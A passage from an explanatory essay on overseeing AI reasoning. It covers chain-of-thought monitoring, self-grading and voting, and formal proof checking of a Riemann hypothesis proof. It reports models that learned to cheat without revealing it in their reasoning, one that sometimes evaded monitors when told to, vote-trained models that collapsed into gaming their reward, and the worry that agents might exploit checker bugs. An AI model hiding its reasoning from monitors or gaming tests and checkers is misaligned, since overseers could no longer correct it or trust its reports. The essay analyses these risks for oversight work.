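This advantage depends partly on how developers train the model. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. This is overoptimisation again, this time of the reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* found that models trained under heavy pressure of this kind could keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. Milder preferences could also do harm. For example, a grader that favours tidy reasoning discourages the false starts and doubts that an evaluator might learn most from.

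*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for leaving a model's chain of thought ungraded. Training rewards a model for keeping certain things out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. A chain of thought that isn't graded directly is under less of this pressure, so it may still reveal such an intention.

In making the case for process evaluation, Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding good steps was "inherently safer" than rewarding results, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they trained only reward models and never used one to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test how this would affect its reasoning. Three years later, OpenAI recommends nearly the opposite for training. In guidelines of 29 September 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it says that automated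 graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning.

A developer can avoid some of the conflict by having the model write its private reasoning and a separate solution for the reader. Graders can reward the solution for being clear and complete, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game, and leave the reasoning ungraded so that monitors can use it. The developer then gives up the detailed feedback that step labels provide on the reasoning.

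Developers have found it difficult to keep the chain of thought away from graders during training. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen it during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. In an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, and that the error also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. OpenAI's result suggests that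 limited exposure isn't disastrous, but it is weak evidence about the effects of years of stronger pressure.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train for monitorability directly by rewarding a model when reading its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has none to learn to fool. They tested this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. These results are promising but come from one group's experiments. A chain of thought can also earn the reward without showing how the model reached its answer. For example, "divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1/4" fully predicts the answer 1/4, even if the model actually simplified 16/64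 by crossing out the sixes.

### Monitorability in 2026

At first, the evidence on monitoring was encouraging. OpenAI found that models that think for longer are easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder. It also found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers tested whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. Most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. This is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning would have difficulty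 disguising it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these figures from Astra's system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

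OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. A model can behave better while being harder to monitor, but its better behavior is then harder to establish. OpenAI had warned in March that evaluations could overestimate the safety of models that can reshape their reasoning when they are being watched. The safety overview concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

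Astra doesn't look like an isolated case. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs in OpenAI's models: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. The first matters because a model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to write out its reasoning. They found that silent reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. In the March study, however, one form of reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold, so its effect probably depends on how developers do it.

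Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models scale. However, the Russian business outlet Инк reports that in some of the same study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Architecture is the factor developers can most easily choose. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each word. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

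According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on capability limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one. The criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its published perplexity figures come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

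## AI systems that grade their own reasoning

A developer who doubts a model's reasoning can ask the same model to check it. This is inexpensive, and the grader improves along with the generator because they are the same model. But whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

Researchers discuss four set-ups under this heading. In self-correction, a model revises its own answer, and the correction is called intrinsic if the model gets no outside information. A model can also score several of its own answers so that the developer can keep the best. In self-training, the model's own scores or votes supply the reward for further training. Finally, the grader can be a sibling model, a separate model from the same developer or one trained on much the same data.

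### What a second look can add

A model can catch slips in its reasoning by spending more computation on a problem, even without new information. For example, suppose someone multiplies 27 by 43 and gets 1,151. Since 27 is divisible by 9, the product must be too, so its digits must add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of 1,151 add up to 8, so the answer is wrong.

Checking can succeed where recall has failed. Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra as soon as they see it in a list. That person already had what they needed to find the right answer.

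Someone who firmly believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney will give that answer, approve it when they reread it, and pick it from a list. Without an atlas or another person to consult, more thought is unlikely to change their mind. Self-grading can therefore make better use of what a model knows, but it can't supply facts that the model has never learned and can't work out.

### The generation–verification gap

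Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from grading its own answers. They took many answers to each question, gave more weight to those that the grader rated highly, and compared the average quality before and after:

generation–verification gap = average quality of the reweighted answers − average quality of the raw answers.

If the grader only accepts or rejects answers, reweighting means discarding the rejected ones. In the earlier example of an imperfect evaluator, 10% of all answers were correct and 50% of the accepted ones were, so the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap is zero if the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most 1 point, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the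 gain by the share of answers the generator gets wrong. In the example, this is 40/90, or 44%.

The researchers used base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded each answer once. On primary-school and competition mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap if they reasoned in writing before giving a score. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

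The gap almost vanished on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, and grading its own answers raised that by less than half a percentage point. One would expect this if the model either knows a fact or doesn't.

The results on sudoku are more surprising, because a completed grid is much easier to check than to fill in. Song and colleagues used four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved only 9% of them, but selecting among its answers raised this to about 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Complexity theory guarantees that a short checking procedure exists, but a model still has to carry it out correctly. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data contained plenty of graded mathematics but few checked sudokus.

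When one model graded another, the gap widened as the grader became more capable. It narrowed as the generator became more capable, presumably because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Using a small model to grade a large one did not reliably produce any gain. When a model grades itself, it becomes both a better grader and a better generator as it improves, so its gap could widen or narrow.

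### Revising an answer without new information

A positive gap shows that a model can choose among its answers better than chance. Revising an answer is harder, because the model has to decide whether anything is wrong and then find something better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those gains depended on ground-truth labels, which had told the system when to stop revising:

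| | First answer | Two rounds of revision, no labels | Revision that stops once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, primary-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, primary-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The labels alone can raise a model's score from 70 to 100 on a test of 100 four-option questions. If a label reveals which 30 answers are wrong, the model can guess among the other three options and gain 10 correct answers on average. A second round of guessing gains 10 more, and a third gets everything right. The model would appear to correct itself perfectly even if it couldn't tell whether any of its answers were right.

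Without labels, the model also changes answers that were right. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *a* the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it spoils a correct one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

Revising its answers makes a model more accurate only if *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's initial accuracy, *a* is the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and *b* is the share of its correct answers that it spoils. If the model starts at 50% accuracy, *a* needs to be only slightly larger than *b*. At 95%, which is about where GPT-4 started in mathematics, *a* must be more than 19 times *b*. A model can therefore be a fairly good judge of its own work and still lose accuracy by revising it.

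The size of the decline varied. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its drop on common-sense questions amounts to four answers. The wording of the request also mattered. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, to verify its answer and explain, two rounds of revision lowered its accuracy by only half a point in both mathematics and common-sense questions. GPT-3.5's large drop on common-sense questions probably occurred because it was asked to look for problems when several wrong options sounded plausible. For the strongest models, there is better evidence that revision didn't help than that it does harm.

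Huang and colleagues found two other reasons why earlier results looked too good. In a writing task, the request for revision had stated requirements that were missing from the original instructions. Once they put these in the original instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1. Other studies had compared several rounds of revision with a single answer, which ignores the extra computation. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. The copies gained something from the extra attempts, but less than they would have gained from a vote. With nine responses per problem, the method solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

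### What reinforcement learning changed

The models in these two studies had little or no training in checking their own work. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that often check a step, find a mistake and go back before they answer. These models need no outside information to correct themselves, but their training depended on it. Ground-truth answers determined which attempts earned a reward, so the models learned to revise in ways that tended to produce correct answers.

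*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. When the paper's own proof-writing model was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, although a separately trained grader could easily find the flaws. The model could improve the proof once it had the grader's criticisms, so it was better at repairing mistakes than at noticing them.

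The online essay *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes a similar experience with using AI models for mathematical research. The models' proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote more convincing proofs than its predecessors, so the flaws took longer to find. This is one person's impression of models that are now old, but it fits what Shao and colleagues found. A reward for final answers improves a model's checking only where better checking leads to more correct final answers, and a proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key.

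### Graders that make the same mistakes

If a model judges its own work poorly, another model can grade it as well. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same errors. Suppose each grader misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the graders are identical, the second misses everything the first missed, so 10% still get through. If the second catches half of what the first missed, 5% get through.

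Adding more graders doesn't remove the errors they all miss. Suppose each grader misses 10% of errors, including 2% that no model of this kind can detect, and that their other misses are independent. Two graders together would miss about 2.7% of errors, and a hundred would miss 2%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

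A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will accept the wrong answer. Shared mistakes also make voting less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right for only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, so shared mistakes may not fully explain its lower accuracy.

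Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because they are usually right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 83% of the time, their similarity is about 0.5. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

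Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee neutral marking.

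Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, developers who choose the most capable grader will tend to get one that makes many of the same mistakes as the model it grades. But their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and they did not establish what causes the trend. Models might share fewer mistakes in longer work, where there are many more ways to go wrong.

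### When a model prefers its own writing

A grader may show self-preference, rating its own text above text that people consider equally good, even without sharing a false belief. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other models.

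A model that prefers its own summary isn't biased if that summary is better. But suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60%. At least one of them must be favouring itself, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. Panickssery and colleagues found that the self-preference scores for each pair of models also added up to more than 100%.

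Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own writing. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred summaries written by others when these were labelled as their own. These results suggest that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that they have not proved it.

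The judgements also depended partly on the order of the two summaries. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. The researchers averaged over both orders to remove this effect. A developer can also hide authorship labels from a grader, but removing every trace of a model's style is harder.

### Training on one's own votes

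In self-training, a grader's mistakes carry over into the next version of the model. Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers to primary-school mathematics problems, trained each model on the answers it had accepted, and repeated the process. The generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for all four model sizes they tested, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model, which they examined more closely, became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. It had probably been rejecting rare correct answers along with the wrong ones.

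Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used votes instead of grades to reward a model. The model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. On two of the three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third, which had about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did with training on the correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

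The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell, because the model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This is extreme overoptimisation. The reward depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the highest reward.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in several ways. They decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of the training problems was enough for this. They kept training stable by taking all the votes from the original model, so that training could not change the votes. They also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without labels by how strongly the votes agreed. Training on easy problems is less useful to a developer who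 wants the model to learn to solve problems that are currently too hard for it.

Later experiments suggest that collapse is common. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), all but one of the models eventually failed when their reward came from majority votes or their own confidence. The exception, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable with votes but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. Collapse doesn't always destroy a model's reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on votes did about as well on other tasks after the collapse as before it. They may have learned mainly to put a fixed wrong answer at the end of fairly orderly reasoning.

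### Why voting works at all

Voting helps even though the votes contain nothing that the model didn't already produce. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, training on votes makes the model increasingly certain of its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time would learn to give it every time, but one that gives it 40% of the time would learn never to give it if one wrong answer were more common.

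*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training on many problems can do better. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters using a whole batch of problems, and the same parameters produce the answers to all of them. In a typical batch, less than 1% of the change in a model's response to a problem comes from that problem's own label. The result therefore depends on whether the wrong labels all push the parameters in the same direction.

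When wrong labels push equally hard in unrelated directions, their combined push grows with the square root of their number, so 64 of them push only about 8 times as hard as one. If all 64 pushed the same way, they would push 64 times as hard. The useful signal from correct labels has a shared direction, so in a large enough batch it outweighs unrelated errors, however common they are.

In tests on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues found that training on majority votes moved the parameters, on average, in the same direction as training on the correct answers, to within measurement error. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed, but they estimated that the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those. Reversing up to 30% of the true labels at random also left the direction unchanged. In theory, reversing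 a share ε at random shrinks the expected step to 1 − 2ε of its original size, so a 30% error rate leaves 40%. When they instead reversed the same share by marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, the step no longer followed the original direction.

As with the two graders, the harm depends more on whether the mistakes are shared than on how many there are. This may also explain why Shafayat and colleagues' model could improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse. At first, its wrong votes differed from problem to problem, but a fixed final answer earns a reward on every problem, so every problem can push the model towards it. For the same reason, Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where a model's misconceptions are widespread. Even in their own runs, the model trained on correct answers ended up ahead of the one trained on votes.

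### A grader that is itself graded

*DeepSeekMath-V2* provides the strongest evidence that a model can learn to judge its own reasoning. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors, or 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a grader to describe the faults in a proof and predict its score.

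The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, experts also scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a second grader, called a meta-verifier. It checks whether the faults reported in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the first grader's proof scores less accurate. The meta-verifier supplied these quality figures, so they aren't independent evidence.

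The researchers then trained a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same format. The grader's score for the proof counted for 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on whether the generator's own score matched the grader's, and on whether its analysis was sound. Leaving aside intermediate scores and assuming a sound analysis whenever the scores match, the rewards were:

| Grader's verdict on the proof | Generator's verdict on its own proof | Reward |
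|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Flawed | 0.76 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 0.24 |
| Flawed | Correct | 0 |

A generator that can't find a correct proof gets a higher reward for labeling its proof as flawed. It can get a much higher reward by finding the fault and fixing it. But a wrong proof also gets the full reward if the generator labels it correct and the grader accepts it, so this method depends heavily on the grader's accuracy.

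After this training, the generator improved its proofs when it repeatedly assessed and rewrote them. The proofs it rated best out of 32 attempts were also clearly better than average. DeepSeek's own grader judged both results. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then used the analyses to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed 64 checks. Experts marked its contest solutions and found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university-level competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and it could usually identify what was wrong with the others.

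This is an advance on the models that Huang and colleagues tested, whose accuracy fell or barely changed when they reviewed their own work. But the improvement also depended on outside labels from experts, who scored both the proofs and the analyses. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and labelling by hand took longer, so experts at first worked from faults that the grader had proposed. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without experts. It analysed each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score, and if it confirmed no faults, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements.

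Repeated analysis works well for faults that the grader sometimes notices. If it has a 10% chance of spotting a fault each time, 64 independent attempts have a more than 99.8% chance of finding it. If it has no chance of spotting the fault, 64 attempts are no better than one, and the system will label the proof correct and train on that label. The expert checks suggest that such faults are uncommon in contest mathematics, where experts can still recognise a wrong proof. They give less assurance about proofs that the experts can't judge either.

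## Correction from outside: tests, experiments and proof checkers

An atlas will correct someone who believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Atlases contain mistakes too, but their misprints don't depend on what the reader believes, so the atlas is no more likely to be wrong about Australia than about a country the reader knows well.

External feedback is information about an answer's correctness that does not come from the generator's own judgement, such as a test result or a measurement. It is useful because its errors don't depend on the generator's beliefs. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high does so whether the chemist expected 60 degrees or 80.

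Feedback can also be partly external. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that counts the days between two dates, along with a test for it. The programmer wants Monday to Wednesday to count as two days, but the system assumes that both end dates count. It writes a function that returns three and a test that expects three, so the test passes. The test ran outside the system, but its expected result came from the same assumption as the function.

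Independence from the generator's beliefs doesn't prevent gaming. A proof checker can't be charmed, but it may have a bug, and training that rewards passing the check also rewards finding the bug. The main sources of external feedback differ a good deal in this respect:

| Source | Speed | Cost | What it covers | How a generator could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Minutes to hours | Computing time, plus the work of writing a formal proof | Whether a proof establishes one exact statement | Prove a different statement, add an assumption or exploit a bug |
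| Software tests | Seconds to hours | Low once someone has written them | The cases tested | Treat the tested cases specially or tamper with the tests |
| Experiments | Days to years | Often high | The quantities measured, under the conditions tried | Choose favourable conditions or measurements |
| Results in use | Months to decades | Falls on the users | Whatever users notice | Hide faults until people depend on the product |

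A proof checker is fast and hard to game, but it works only on questions that people can state exactly. One recently settled a claim about a famous question of this kind, and no human evaluator could have checked that claim unaided.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* and so on. Mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how closely the number of primes below a given value follows its expected pattern.

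On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, he published a four-page note and a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function.

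The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof a day later. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Human referees have taken far longer to check long proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees reviewed it for four years and ended up 99% sure it was correct. Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, then started a project to check it by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

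A rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis may offer a closer comparison. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft without AI assistance, which another mathematician announced within hours of Alpöge's. Masullo had shared his work with colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still working through it. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the draft was unfinished, but it shows how much longer people need to check an argument in ordinary prose.

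### What the kernel checks

A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this.

Every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3. To prove this in Lean, an author can start with *n* = 6*k*, where *k* is a whole number, and must then supply a number *m* and a proof that *n* = 3*m*. The right choice is *m* = 2*k*. The kernel checks that the accompanying proof establishes 6*k* = 3 × 2*k*, using rules of arithmetic that Lean has already derived from definitions and axioms. If the author supplies 3*k* by mistake, the kernel will reject any proof they attach, because 6*k* = 3 × 3*k* doesn't hold for every *k*.

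People rarely write proofs at this level of detail. They use shortcuts, which a much larger part of Lean expands into elementary steps. A mistake in that larger part normally does no harm, because the kernel checks the expanded steps. Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Lean* that this design, a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, makes the language well suited to mathematics done with AI. The kernel's check doesn't depend on how fluent a proof is or how its author found it. Even if Claude were better at number theory than every living mathematician, a wrong step in its proof would be no more likely to pass.

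But the kernel establishes only that a certain formal statement follows from certain axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the axioms are acceptable, and that the result came from a working kernel. The joint statement answers four questions about such claims that, as Xataka explains, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November, eight days before the announcement. He asked whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

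### Confirming the statement

Suppose the formal statement had been "every zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1 has real part 1/2". This is true only because the function has no zeros in that region. Lean would accept a fairly short proof of it, and a hurried reader might mistake the statement for the Riemann hypothesis.

In this case, the statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe developing the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement. It is one line long and means that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then *s* has real part 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib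 assigns a placeholder and the statement excludes that point.) Because people had written this line before the proof existed, Claude could not choose a version that was easier to prove.

A library could still define the familiar name to mean something else. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains its statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. A doctored copy of Mathlib could have invalidated this comparison, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

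In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that the proof is logically flawless and that it also passed checkers built by members of the Lean community. But mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question. More checkers can't resolve this, because they would all be checking the same formal statement.

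### Assumptions, hostile code and kernel bugs

A Lean author can declare anything to be an axiom, including the theorem they want to prove. The kernel will accept a proof that relies on it, because the conclusion does follow from the assumption. Sutherland therefore listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only the three that Lean users normally accept. (Two of these say when Lean may treat certain things as equal, and the third lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.)

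Later work on the same proof shows why the list matters. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of some other number systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the new code compiles and relies on three additional axioms, which Axiom Math had disclosed. Each axiom is supposed to express a theorem from the literature, and the result is conditional on all three until someone confirms that they do.

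Malicious code was a more unusual concern, because Lean is a general-purpose programming language and opening someone's proof can mean running their program. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the proof files can spoil the verification or destroy files. For instance, it could alter the part of Lean that reports which axioms a theorem uses. The community avoided this by exporting the proof to a file that contains only data, which the checkers could read without running anything Alpöge or Claude had written. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export. One rebuild ran on a machine with no network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 61.5 billion bytes matched.

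The kernel might also have a bug that lets a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that few such bugs had come to light before 2026, but that AI models became very good at finding them that year. People began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do so unless someone told it to, but there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers.

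The usual protection is to run several kernels written by different people. Lean (2026) points out that disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that would otherwise go unnoticed. As with AI graders, this works only if the checkers don't share mistakes. Different programmers using different languages are unlikely to make the same slip, but their kernels all implement the same logic, so a flaw in the logic would affect them all. Breitner's con-leche and another checker, con-ron, address this risk. Each comes with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

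The original proof and a shorter version that appeared on 25 November passed all of these:

| Checker | What sets it apart | Original proof | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The reference version, in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Accepted |
| nanoda | Separately written in Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Accepted every compiled module | Accepted |
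| con-leche | Proved unable to accept a false proof | Accepted the export | Accepted |
| con-ron | Proved unable to accept a false proof | Accepted the export | Accepted |

Sutherland's records show how quickly this happened. On the day of the announcement, the library had finished compiling by 16:43 UTC, Lean's kernel had accepted every module by about 18:17, and nanoda had accepted the full export by 19:06. When he updated the page at 22:05, two further checks were still running, including a check of the export by Lean's kernel. The next day's joint statement lists Lean's kernel among the checkers that had examined the export.

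Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a model from the same family as the one that found the proof also helped operate the checkers. The risk that the agent misreported a result is small, because both published their outputs, Rubinstein also published his scripts, and many other people got the same results.

The proof could be wrong only if every one of these checkers failed on it, or if number theorists misread a one-line statement and the definitions behind it. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something odd at "approximately zero". This is the clearest case so far in which a very large capability gap did not affect the accuracy of the verdict. That result depended on a statement that people had already agreed on and on a generator that could supply a complete formal proof, a certificate in the earlier sense.

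### Shortening a proof without understanding it

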